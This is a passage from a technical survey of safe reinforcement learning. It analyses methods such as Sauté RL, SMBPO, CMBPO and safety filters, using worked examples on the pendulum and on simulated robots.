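Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the lost reward and the total violation both grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps T. Quadrupling T only doubles the bound, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result requires a finite number of states and actions and a known safety cost function. It limits only the total violation, not the violation in any one stretch of time.

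### Budgets under random outcomes

Another way to use the remaining budget is to forbid actions that would make it impossible to finish safely. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, do this for agents that learn only from recorded data. They first ignore the reward and estimate the lowest expected safety cost that can follow each action. They allow an action only if this estimate is no larger than the remaining budget.

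In a deterministic environment, updating the budget with Sauté's rule keeps such an agent safe, but the method fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent has 10 units left and there is no discounting. An action costs nothing now but is equally likely to lead to a state where the least possible future cost is 4 or to one where it is 14. The expected future cost is 9, so the action passes the check. But if the agent reaches the second state, it needs at least 14 units and has only 10, so no allowed action remains.

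Brahmanage and Kumar change the update so that the budget depends on the state the agent reaches. The new budget is the least expected cost from that state, plus the slack the agent had before. In the example the slack was 10 − 9 = 1, so the agent continues with 15 in the bad case and 5 in the good one. It now always has an allowed action, and the average budget is still 10. They prove that any policy restricted in this way satisfies the original limit in expectation, provided the limit is achievable and the cost estimates are exact. Because the limit holds only on average, the episode with the bad outcome exceeds its original budget. Under Sauté's infinite penalty, the optimal policy would avoid the gamble if it had a safe alternative. If it had none, no almost-surely safe policy would exist.

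Their method kept the average safety cost between 57% and 81% of the limit in each of three groups of benchmark tasks, 38 tasks in all. In a small grid world where they could compute the exact optimum, its return was slightly below the optimum when movements were noisy and matched it as the noise disappeared.

### Language-model decoding

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté's construction to text generation. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and z starts at 10 and falls by a learned cost model's harmfulness score. The system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several continuations at a time and keeps the best of those that a trained critic predicts will finish within budget. Appending a token is deterministic, so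 the Gaussian-noise problem does not arise, and Ji and colleagues prove a counterpart of Theorem 3. However, the search tries only a limited number of continuations and does not compute the optimal policy. On a standard set of test prompts, 100% of responses stayed within budget with Beaver-7B-v3, a model that already had safety training, and 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had none. These rates depend on the learned cost model, so a harmful response that it scores as harmless counts as safe.

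## Sauté MBPO and Sauté PETS on the pendulum: what was measured

Most of the evidence for Sauté RL comes from agents that learn without a model. Sootla and colleagues applied their wrapper to MBPO and PETS in a single experiment and report that they "lose some performance, but guarantee safety in both cases".

The task is the pendulum from OpenAI Gym, in which a motor at the pivot has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Episodes last 200 steps by default. With θ as the pole's angle from upright in radians, ω as its angular velocity and a as the torque, which must lie between −2 and 2, the reward per step is

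r = 1 − (θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 a²) / (π² + 6.404)

A motionless upright pole earns 1, and the worst possible state and action earn 0. The safety cost depends only on the angle, now in degrees:

l = 1 − |θ − 25| / 50 if θ is between −25° and 75°, and 0 otherwise

The goal of holding the pole upright conflicts with the safety limit because the unsafe zone includes the upright position. Each step with the pole upright uses 0.5 of the safety budget of 30, so the budget allows 60 such steps.

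Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, then tested Sauté MBPO on 100 episodes per seed and Sauté PETS on 25. They show the results as box plots and give no figures for return, so there is no published percentage for the loss. They don't name the baseline in their text. It is most likely the same method without the Sauté wrapper, since MBPO and PETS each have their own plot. A Lagrangian version of MBPO is less likely, because in slides for a conference talk Sootla and colleagues list the difficulty of building model-based versions as a drawback of earlier safe methods.

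Both implementations come from the software library *MBRL-Lib* (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021). Its MBPO matched the original results on most of five tasks but fell well short on the half-cheetah. Pineda and colleagues had more trouble with PETS, and left out a direct comparison with the original because the gap was so large. On two small balancing tasks, their PETS did about as well as their MBPO, though it was less stable on one of them. If the unconstrained PETS in the pendulum experiment was also weaker than the original, the loss measured against it is weak evidence of how Sauté would affect a well-tuned planner.

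### Comparison with PPO, TRPO and SAC

The model-free agents had the same task and budget, and their Sauté versions never went over budget in testing. Sauté SAC performed best overall, while Sauté TRPO came closest to its Lagrangian counterpart. The training conditions differed in several ways.

| Sauté version of | Code base | Real steps of training | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, TRPO | OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents | 300,000 | 5 × 100 |
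| SAC | OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents | 60,000 | 5 × 100 |
| MBPO | MBRL-Lib | Not reported | 5 × 100 |
| PETS | MBRL-Lib | Not reported | 5 × 25 |

The step counts come from 300 epochs, each with 1,000 steps for PPO and TRPO and 200 for SAC. Sauté SAC did better in tests with networks of 256 units per layer than with 64. Comparing Sauté MBPO with Sauté SAC can't isolate the effect of the learned model, even though MBPO also trains its policy with soft actor-critic, because the two use different code and MBPO's settings aren't reported.

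The table's most important omission is the number of real steps that MBPO and PETS used, since saving real data is the main reason to use them. Without that number, the experiment shows that the wrapper can be combined with a learned model, but not that the combination reaches a safe policy with less experience than Sauté SAC.

Repeating the experiment would take some work. The code released by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) as *Sauté and Simmer RL* lists pendulum experiments for SAC, PPO, TRPO and CPO, but none for MBPO or PETS. OmniSafe, a separate library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements Sauté for on-policy methods such as PPO and TRPO, which learn only from data that the current policy has collected. MBPO and PETS are not on-policy methods.

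### How much return the budget has to cost

Some loss of return could be unavoidable because the agent must respect a limit that the unconstrained agent ignores. On this task, this unavoidable loss is very small.

The safety cost falls as the pole leans to the negative side, from 0.5 per step when upright to 0.1 at −20° and zero at −25°. The motor's torque limits how far from upright it can hold the pole. In Gym's pendulum, gravity accelerates the pole by 15 sin θ and a torque a adds 3a, so holding the pole still takes a torque of magnitude 5 |sin θ|. This is 1.71 at −20°, within the limit of 2, but 2.11 at −25°. The furthest the motor can hold the pole on that side is −23.6°, where the safety cost is 0.028 per step.

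Leaning at −20° reduces the reward by only 0.8%, since θ² is 0.122 and the torque term is 0.003. If the swing-up takes 50 steps and leaves 150, the options compare as follows.

| Behaviour in the last 150 steps | Safety cost | Return from those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Upright throughout | 75 | 150 |
| Steady lean of −15° | 30 | 149.4 |
| Steady lean of −20° | 15 | 148.8 |
| Upright until the budget is nearly gone, then hanging | 30 | About 95 |
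| Hanging throughout | 0 | 59 |

The swing-up itself doesn't have to use much of the budget. The pendulum is symmetrical, so the controller can bring the pole up from the negative side, where the unsafe zone starts only at −25°. The motor can also lift the pole to −20° in one swing from 120° on the other side, so the earlier swings can stay outside the zone.

The safety budget therefore reduces an ideal controller's return by less than 1%. A loss large enough to notice in a box plot must come mostly from the learning algorithm, the learned model or the way the wrapper presents the problem. The fourth row illustrates how large such a loss can be. A controller that keeps the pole upright until the budget no longer allows it, and never learns to lean it, loses more than a third of the return from those steps.

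The last row shows that staying safe on this task is easy if return is ignored. If the motor never switches on, the pole hangs for all 200 steps, the return is 79 and there is no safety cost. Knowing that a controller stayed within budget on this task is therefore of little use without knowing its return.

### Whether the ensemble has to learn the budget

Sauté's wrapper computes the safety state z exactly in the real environment, but in a model rollout z has to be predicted. MBRL-Lib's default model outputs every dimension of the observation, plus the reward if the user chooses to learn it, according to Facebook Research's documentation page *General utilities package*. An appended safety state would be one of those dimensions, so by default the ensemble would have to learn the budget update from data, as it does the motion of the pole.

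The learned model doesn't need to predict z. The safety cost in this task is a known function of the angle, so a programmer can compute the new z from the predicted states. Sootla and colleagues don't say whether they computed z this way or had the model predict it, and the choice could affect both safety and return.

One weakness of a learned update is that the changes in z are small. The wrapper divides z by the budget, so an upright step lowers it by 0.5/30, or 0.017, while the angular velocity can change by about 1 in a single step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that MBPO's networks learned small outputs poorly and predicted values near zero. If that happened to z, the imagined budget would never run out. MBPO's rollouts and PETS's plans would still start with the correct z, but no PETS plan would predict a violation until the real budget had run out. Since Sauté PETS reportedly stayed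 safe, its predictions of z can't have been that bad.

Second, the networks predict Gaussian distributions, so the predicted z can rise, which never happens in the real task. A particle with z slightly below zero at one step may be slightly above it at the next and start earning ordinary rewards again, which weakens the penalty just where the agent needs it. Computing z from the predicted angle would fix this, although errors in the angle would still affect z.

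### Sauté MBPO: a critic for the rest of the episode

MBPO's rollouts last only a few steps, but its critic estimates the return from everything that follows. Because the critic is trained on both the state and z, it can assign a lower value to an agent with 5 units of budget left than to one with 25, long before either goes over budget. MBPO can therefore learn to lean the pole early in the episode to save budget for later.

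The critic also makes the effective penalty large, because it counts the future rewards the agent loses. Suppose the agent runs out of budget with 90 steps left, each of which could have earned it a reward of about 1. Even if the penalty n is 0, so that exceeding the budget only stops the rewards, the agent loses a discounted return of about 60 at γ = 0.99. Leaning instead of standing upright reduces the reward by less than 0.01 per step.

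The critic has to learn all this from data, and much of the early data is of little use. An agent that has learned to swing the pole up but not to save its safety budget keeps the pole upright from step 50 and runs out of budget at step 110. Every action in the remaining 90 steps, 45% of the episode, earns the same penalty. MBPO starts its rollouts from random stored states, so nearly half of the rollouts from such episodes contain no information about how to balance the pole or use the budget well.

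The critic must also represent a sudden drop in value at z = 0, and neural networks tend to smooth such drops. The policy leaves some budget unused or lets the pole drop too soon if the estimated value falls too early, and goes over budget if it falls too late. Sootla and colleagues list the larger state as a general limitation of their approach and note that a Lagrangian method may need less data.

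The pendulum's observation also leaves out the time step. The agent receives the sine and cosine of the angle, the angular velocity and z, which don't show whether 10 or 100 steps remain. This hardly matters for an agent that finds the −20° lean, which would use only 20 units of the safety budget over an entire episode. It would matter more in a task where the agent had to choose when to use its budget.

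### Sauté PETS: the limits of a short plan

PETS has no critic in its standard form, so nothing beyond its planning horizon affects which action it chooses. Sootla and colleagues don't report their horizon, so the calculations below use the 25 steps and 20 particles from the earlier description of PETS.

Keeping the pole upright for a 25-step plan uses 12.5 units of the safety budget, so leaning doesn't improve the plan until less than that remains. If the pole is upright at step 50, reaching that point takes 35 steps and uses 17.5 units. Suppose PETS then spreads the remaining budget evenly over each new plan. It uses 4% of what remains at each step, and the pole leans a little further each time. Around step 155, the pole reaches the furthest angle the motor can hold. The budget then lasts another 25 steps, so the pole has to fall about 20 steps before the episode ends. This loses up to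 12 units of return, compared with 0.6 for a steady lean of −15° from the start. The figures depend on the assumed horizon, but the loss would occur even with a perfect model.

Planning only a short way ahead is less of a safety problem on the pendulum, because the pole can easily leave the unsafe zone. With full torque towards the negative side, an upright pole leaves the zone in seven steps and uses about 2.5 units. The motor can then brake it before it swings up into the zone from the other side. A 25-step plan predicts a violation early enough for the planner to make this move. If leaving the zone took 40 steps, the same planner could go too far into it before any plan predicted a penalty.

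Averaging over particles causes a different problem. Suppose a risky plan would earn G more than the best safe plan if nothing went wrong, but a fraction p of its particles go over budget with m steps of the plan left. At each of those m steps, such a particle loses the ordinary reward r and pays the penalty n. PETS prefers the risky plan if

G > p m (r + n), or equivalently p < G / (m (r + n))

Standing upright for 25 steps earns 0.19 more than leaning at −20°. If n = 0 and the violation occurs at the last step of the plan, PETS accepts any p below 0.19, so up to three of the 20 particles can go over budget. With n = 200, the threshold is 0.001, and one such particle rules out the plan.

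The threshold rises when the safe alternative is poor. If the budget is too low to allow a lean and the only safe plan is to let the pole fall, G can be as high as 15. Even with n = 200, the planner may then accept a plan in which one particle in 20 goes over budget at the last step. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 on the double pendulum. They give no value for the single pendulum, but the default in their code appears to be 0.

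A higher penalty can't help when no particle goes over budget. If a plan has a 1% chance of going over budget, all 20 particles stay within it 82% of the time, and the plan looks safe whatever the value of n. The search also favours plans whose particles happened to do well. PETS replans at each step, which gives it another chance to detect the danger, and this works as long as the violation can still be avoided.

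### What 500 and 125 test episodes can show

Sootla and colleagues describe the MBPO and PETS results only as a guarantee of safety, which presumably means that no test episode exceeded the budget. But a finite number of test episodes can only put an upper limit on how often violations occur.

If each episode has an independent probability p of going over budget, the probability of N episodes without a violation is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p, the largest value that N episodes without a violation can't rule out at 95% confidence. This limit is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is called the rule of three. For the 500 episodes of Sauté MBPO, the limit is 0.6%, or one episode in 167. For the 125 episodes of Sauté PETS, it is 2.4%, or one in 42. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 episodes without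 a violation.

These limits are too optimistic, because the episodes are not independent. All 100 episodes of one MBPO seed use the same trained policy, the pendulum has no randomness of its own, and every test starts with the pole close to hanging straight down. A policy that passes the first episode will very probably pass the next 99. PETS draws new random action sequences at every decision, so its episodes may vary more, but all episodes of one seed still use the same ensemble.

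Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of episodes per seed and ρ is the correlation between episodes of the same seed. The table uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), where N is the corrected number of observations.

| Correlation ρ | MBPO: effective episodes | MBPO: upper limit | PETS: effective episodes | PETS: upper limit |
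|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 46 | 6.3% | 37 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 5 | 45% |

Nobody has published the correlation for this experiment, so the middle row is only an illustration. Even a weak correlation removes most of the advantage of running 100 episodes per seed instead of 25.

The bottom row instead shows how often a new training run could produce an unsafe policy. With five safe runs out of five, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. More training runs would lower that figure, but more test episodes would not. A designer who plans to retrain for each new robot needs to know how reliable the training is, whereas one who plans to deploy a single trained policy can test that policy as often as needed.

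The experiment also can't show whether MBPO or PETS makes good use of the remaining budget when episodes differ, because Sauté TRPO hardly needed z on the same pendulum.

### Violations while the model is still learning

All the reported safety results for Sauté MBPO and Sauté PETS come from tests after training. Sootla and colleagues don't report how often either method exceeded its safety budget while learning. In principle, an agent can make some of its mistakes in model rollouts instead of in the environment, but the first model is trained only on the initial data and is least accurate in states outside it.

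*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this stage with a method that trains a policy partly on imagined data, as MBPO does, and adds a second network as a safety filter. At each state, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

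The filter learns entirely from model rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the state is safe and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. If either condition fails, it receives −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for γ = 0.99, and the rollout ends. High uncertainty is therefore penalised as heavily as an unsafe state. In Sauté PETS, by contrast, disagreement between the networks matters only if it leads some particles to lower rewards, so the method treats an unfamiliar region as safe if all the networks happen to predict low safety costs there.

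The filter's value Q also has a direct interpretation. Eisele and colleagues prove that the expected time until the agent leaves the safe and certain region is at least

log_γ [ (1 − Q (1 − γ)) / 2 ]

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps. The bound assumes that Q is exact, but in practice Q is another learned estimate.

The method starts with some real data and then alternates between training the model, the filter and the policy. As the filtered policy collects data, the region where the model's uncertainty is low grows, so the next filter can permit more actions. On a cart-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker, the method matched or exceeded the performance of established safe methods, with at least 100 times fewer failures during training.

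The filter uses a set of failure states instead of a budget. To apply it to the pendulum task, a designer would have to append z to the state and count z < 0 as a failure, which would again require the model to predict z. The filter's safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate where the ensemble is certain. Eisele and colleagues check this by experiment but do not prove it.

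## Safe MBPO: penalising failures that the model foresees

Safe model-based policy optimization (SMBPO) modifies MBPO so that the agent can learn about failures in model rollouts instead of causing them all in the real environment. An engineer specifies which states count as failures, such as a robot lying on the ground, and the agent has to earn as much reward as possible without entering one, rather than staying within a safety budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) shows how large the penalty for a failure has to be for the best policy to avoid failures completely.

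### Irrecoverable states

An agent that only checks for failure states one step ahead will notice some of them too late to avoid them. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs up to 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead of the car when it is at full speed, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable because, although it is not itself a failure, every sequence of actions from it leads to one. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state.

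The theory assumes that there is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, the agent fails within H* steps whatever it does. With this assumption, the engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics. For the car, braking as hard as possible delays a collision the longest, but a full stop takes at most 2.5 seconds, so an unavoidable collision happens within that time. At ten decisions per second, H* is 25. A model that is accurate over 25 steps can therefore be used to identify every irrecoverable state, which suits MBPO's short rollouts.

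*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the same assumption and points out that smooth dynamics in continuous time violate it. For example, the motor in the Sauté pendulum experiments can hold the pole at up to 23.6° from upright. If failure means falling below the horizontal, a pole at rest slightly beyond 23.6° will fail, but the closer it starts to that angle, the longer the fall takes. Each tenfold reduction in the angle beyond 23.6° adds about 12 steps, so no single H* covers every irrecoverable state. The paper notes that smooth models often predict times to failure with no upper limit, which doesn't match observations of real systems. A learned neural network is usually smooth too, so the problem can appear in the model even if the real machine doesn't have it.

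### How large the penalty has to be

In SMBPO, an agent that enters a failure state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step. To find how large C must be, Thomas and colleagues compare the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome that the agent might be unable to avoid after a safe one.

After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn the maximum reward r_max for H* steps and then −C forever. Its discounted return is at most

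[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least the minimum reward r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min / (1 − γ). The second figure is larger than the first if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With such a C, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one, so an optimal policy that starts in a safe state never fails. The table gives the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1.

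| Steps to failure, H* | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 12.9 | 0.286 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 37,648 | 1.73 | 0.105 |

These penalties look small because they recur forever. With γ = 0.99, a C of 0.106 adds up to 10.6. An agent that fails after ten steps can have earned at most 9.6 by then, and the penalty, discounted by ten steps, cancels exactly that amount. If γ is low compared with the time to failure, the agent hardly notices the penalty when it makes its mistake, so C has to be enormous. (Strictly, the paper's assumption counts H* from the irrecoverable state, one step after the unsafe action. The exponent should then be H* + 1, which raises 0.106 to 0.117.)

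SMBPO's penalty rules out violations, whereas the finite penalty in Sauté RL only makes them rarer. This is because SMBPO's theory assumes deterministic dynamics, under which an unsafe action always leads to failure.

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general version for a single penalty at the moment of failure. Their threshold also depends on the return available from the worst safe state. If that return could be as low as zero, the threshold for γ = 0.99 is 12.7 when failure follows within ten steps and 177 when it follows within a hundred. If even the worst safe state allows a return of 50, the hundred-step threshold drops to about 40, and the ten-step case needs no penalty because staying safe already earns more than failing. Any penalty above the threshold preserves the optimal safe policy, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice a very large penalty can hinder exploration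 and cause numerical problems, as it did in the Sauté ablation.

Many benchmark tasks already contain a penalty of this kind, because they give a walking robot an "alive bonus" b at every step until it falls. Subtracting b from the reward at every step leaves no bonus before a fall and a penalty of −b at every step afterwards. This lowers every policy's return by the same constant, b / (1 − γ), so the ranking of policies does not change, and an alive bonus of b has the same effect as C = b. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their test tasks so that the reward would not already encode the safety goal.

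### The Bellmin operator

The threshold for C ensures safety only if the agent can compute the true values of its actions, which it can't do without the true dynamics. Thomas and colleagues therefore consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. Each action then gets the value of the worst state in its set:

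Q(s, a) ← r̃(s, a) + γ min over s′ in the set of { max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Here r̃ is the reward including the failure penalty. The update is the usual Bellman update with an added minimum, hence the name "Bellmin". Each update multiplies the difference between any two estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single Q. If the model is calibrated, the minimum is taken over a set that includes the true next state, so this pessimistic Q never exceeds the true value.

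The main theorem follows because every unsafe action has a true value below r_min / (1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is below that threshold too. If some action in the current state has a pessimistic value at or above the threshold, the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe.

The theorem gives no guarantee in states where no action reaches the threshold. Far from the data, a calibrated model has to predict a large set of states, and one bad state in the set makes the action look unsafe. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that a suitable action exists in the states the agent has already visited, but they don't test this.

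Calibration is also harder to achieve than it sounds. They suggest using the mean predictions of the networks in the ensemble as the set. But a few points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state, so the set would need a margin around each point, and someone would have to show that the margin is wide enough.

### Averaging instead of the minimum

At each step of a rollout, the implementation picks one network at random, as MBPO does, instead of using the Bellmin operator. The critic therefore learns an average over the networks. Thomas and colleagues found that this worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and hurt exploration.

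The change matters most when the networks disagree. Suppose six out of seven networks predict that an action leads to a state worth 40, while the seventh predicts a failure with a total penalty of 10.6. The minimum is −10.6, but the average is 32.8. If another action leads to a state that all seven networks value at 30, the averaging agent chooses the action that may fail. The total penalty would have to exceed 30, almost three times the theoretical threshold, for the agent to choose the other action. The formula for C therefore no longer guarantees that safe actions rank above unsafe ones.

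Randomness in the environment creates a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics in an appendix. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the agent will then fail with probability at least p, however well it acts, and p-safe otherwise. They assume that the agent fails within H steps of a p-irrecoverable action with probability at least q, where q can't exceed p.

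The outline does not work as written. To find a sufficient C, it divides an inequality by qγ^H − p, which is always negative, without reversing the inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected condition has no positive solution for C. The underlying difficulty is that a p-safe action may still fail with a probability just below p, so raising the penalty can lower its value as much as it lowers the value of a p-irrecoverable action. A working version would need a clear gap between the failure rates of the two kinds of action.

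*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) retains some of the information that averaging discards. Its method also trains on rollouts from a learned model, but a separate critic predicts a distribution for the worst future breach of the safety constraint, which is positive if the agent will violate the constraint. The policy has to keep a high quantile of this distribution below zero. An action with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 looks safe on average, but the 95% quantile of a Gaussian with those values is 0.16. The method would therefore reject the action and let a second policy, trained only for safety, act instead.

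On stabilisation, tracking and navigation tasks, this method caused far fewer violations during training than earlier methods and earned comparable returns. Despite the paper's title, its "certificate" is a learned estimate, not a proof.

### Results on four simulated robots

SMBPO starts with data from a random policy and then follows MBPO's training loop, recalculating C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. The rollouts last ten steps, which worked slightly better than five, and imagined data make up 90% of each training batch. The engineer's definition of failure also applies to predicted states, so the networks don't have to learn what a failure is.

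Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, which fail by falling over, and on a half-cheetah, which fails if its head touches the ground. A failure ends the episode. They ran five seeds of each algorithm and compared SMBPO with ordinary MBPO and four model-free safe methods:

- Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy when a critic predicts danger.
- A Lagrangian method limits the predicted risk of failure.
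- SQRL adds a filter to the Lagrangian method that rejects risky actions.
- RCPO subtracts a penalty based on the predicted risk from the reward.

SMBPO reached similar or better returns than the model-free methods with a fraction of their failures. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but failed more often. Thomas and colleagues plot these results as return against total failures and don't give percentages.

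The settings of the model-free methods may explain part of the gap. Their safety critics used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which Thomas and colleagues chose by following the tuning procedure of the Recovery RL paper. At 0.6, a failure ten steps ahead is weighted by only 0.6%, so it barely affected these critics' estimates. SMBPO used 0.99 throughout. The comparison with MBPO does not have this problem, since the two algorithms differ only in the penalty.

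In an ablation, Thomas and colleagues set C by hand instead of using the formula. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning. In theory, any C above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but while the agent is still learning, a large penalty discourages it from trying actions whose outcome it can't yet predict.

SMBPO doesn't eliminate training violations, not least because the random policy that collects the first data can itself fail.

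### Constrained MBPO: a budget instead of forbidden states

A fixed penalty suits tasks in which every failure is unacceptable, but it can't enforce a nonzero limit on risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a reward but leads to failure. Their example permits the risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the risky action scores the same, so the penalty doesn't steer the agent towards the permitted 10%. Sauté RL avoids this problem by adding the remaining budget to the state, so exceeding the budget becomes a failure state.

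Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, keep the budget as an average constraint and enforce it with constrained policy optimization (CPO), trained on model data. They begin with a bound on how much the safety cost can rise when the policy changes. The real cost of the new policy is at most the cost of the old one, plus the change that the model predicts, plus

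4 δ ε / (1 − γ), where ε = ε_π ε_m + γ/(1 − γ) × (ε_π² + 2 ε_π ε_m)

As in MBPO's bound, ε_π is the policy shift and ε_m is the model error. The factor δ is the largest mismatch between successive cost estimates in the model. Every term contains ε_π, so the allowance for error is zero if the policy stays the same. This makes sense because the agent can measure the old policy's safety cost in the real environment and only needs the model to predict how that cost will change.

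The bound is still too loose to use directly. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.01, ε_m = 0.05 and δ = 1, the allowance is about 44, more than a whole budget of 25. Zanger and colleagues replace the worst-case errors with averages and limit the policy shift and the model error separately. The resulting algorithm no longer has the guarantee, but it uses disagreement within the ensemble to decide how far to rely on the model in two ways:

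- **Share of real data.** If the networks disagree more, the algorithm mixes in more real data. Suppose training starts with 5% real data and the average disagreement later doubles. The share of imagined data then has to fall by half, from 95% to 47.5%.
- **Length of rollouts.** Each rollout stops when its accumulated disagreement reaches a limit, so rollouts are long where the networks agree and short where they don't.

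The experiments used a four-legged Ant that had to keep away from walls it could knock over, a half-cheetah that had to keep away from a moving object, and an Ant that ran in a circle within a safe corridor. Constrained MBPO (CMBPO) matched the final performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real steps. The table shows the safety cost, in thousands, that each method accumulated before finding a policy that met the limit and reached a given return.

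| Task and target return | CMBPO | CPO | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with walls, 2,500 | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Half-cheetah, 3,000 | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Ant in a circle, 2,000 | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO reduced the total cost by factors of about 21, 1.7 and 14 compared with the best model-free method on each task. However, it kept to the limit slightly less closely during training, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor estimates from short rollouts in the early stages. The reduction therefore comes from shorter training rather than safer episodes. The averages are based on only four seeds for CMBPO and two for each of the other methods.

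In the ablation, adaptive rollout lengths mattered more than adaptive mixing. With a fixed schedule of lengths, the value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. CMBPO did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks that includes Point Goal. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to hidden parts of the state and strong correlations between state variables. Their networks can't represent these correlations because they predict a separate variance for each variable.

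### Lagrangian PPO on model data

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, got a model-based method to work on two Safety Gym tasks, with observations modified to make the dynamics easier to learn. They train Lagrangian PPO on rollouts from an ensemble of eight networks and return to the real environment when fewer than two-thirds of the networks they check predict an improvement.

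Jayant and Bhatnagar's rollouts cover only the first 80 steps of a 750-step episode, so they miss most of the safety cost. If the agent compared that partial cost with the full budget of 18, almost any policy would appear to comply. Scaling the budget in proportion to the rollout length gives 18 × 80/750 = 1.92, but agents still exceeded the real limit because the model's cost estimates contain errors. Jayant and Bhatnagar therefore multiply the full budget by a tuning factor β, which they set to 0.02, giving a limit of 0.36, less than a fifth of the proportional one. Lower values of β reduced both safety cost and return, so compensating for model error this way reduces performance. The right β depends on how wrong the model is, and the designer has to find that out by testing in the real environment.

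With eight seeds on Point Goal and Car Goal, the method needed 450,000 real steps to match the return that model-free Lagrangian PPO reached after about 2 million. Jayant and Bhatnagar report that it used a quarter to a third as much data and had about 60% fewer violations in total, so it violated the limit 1.2 to 1.6 times as often per real step. As with CMBPO, the total was lower because the agent finished learning sooner.

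The method needs less real data but more computing time. It took almost six hours for 450,000 steps, whereas Lagrangian PPO took about three minutes for the same number and 14 minutes to converge. The extra computing time is worthwhile for a physical robot but not in a fast simulator.

### Why cautious agents learn worse models

A safety limit can also make the model worse. Jayant and Bhatnagar compared the prediction error of their ensemble on held-out data with and without a safety constraint, using eight random initialisations on Point Goal. As data accumulated, the error fell more slowly under the constraint. Their explanation is that a constrained agent explores fewer kinds of behaviour, so its data contain less information about the dynamics.

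The measured error may understate the consequences for safety. Held-out data usually come from the agent's own experience, so they contain few examples from the places it avoids. The model could therefore be badly wrong near hazards without the test revealing it, and the agent needs accurate predictions there to tell a narrow but safe route from a dangerous one. A penalty as large as those in the SMBPO ablation can create the same problem, because an agent that stays far from failure states collects little data about where recovery becomes impossible.

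Jayant and Bhatnagar found a larger effect on Doggo Goal, where a four-legged robot with 12 action variables walks to a goal. Unconstrained PPO earned a return of 21.3, Lagrangian PPO 1.6 and their own method −0.7. Lagrangian PPO uses no model and still lost more than 90% of the return, so a poor model can't be the only cause. The constraint seems to make the task hard to learn with or without a model, and using one seems to make it slightly harder.

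*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) later reported a similar pattern with a different type of model. In its tests, SafeDreamer, a model-based method that aims for almost no violations, had very low safety costs but gave up a lot of reward. It made no progress on Doggo Goal or the similar Ant Goal, although model-free methods learned both within 5 million steps.

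### Dyna-SAuR: acting only where the model is certain

Dyna-SAuR, the safety-filter method of Eisele and colleagues, addresses both irrecoverable states and limited exploration. In its Walker task, a two-legged robot fails if its body rises above 1.2 metres. Once the robot has jumped too hard, nothing it does in the air can prevent the failure, so a filter has to act before the jump. SMBPO would discourage the jump with a penalty in the reward, whereas Dyna-SAuR relies on its filter to block it. Because the filter treats uncertain predictions as failures, it is closer to the Bellmin operator than to SMBPO's averaging.

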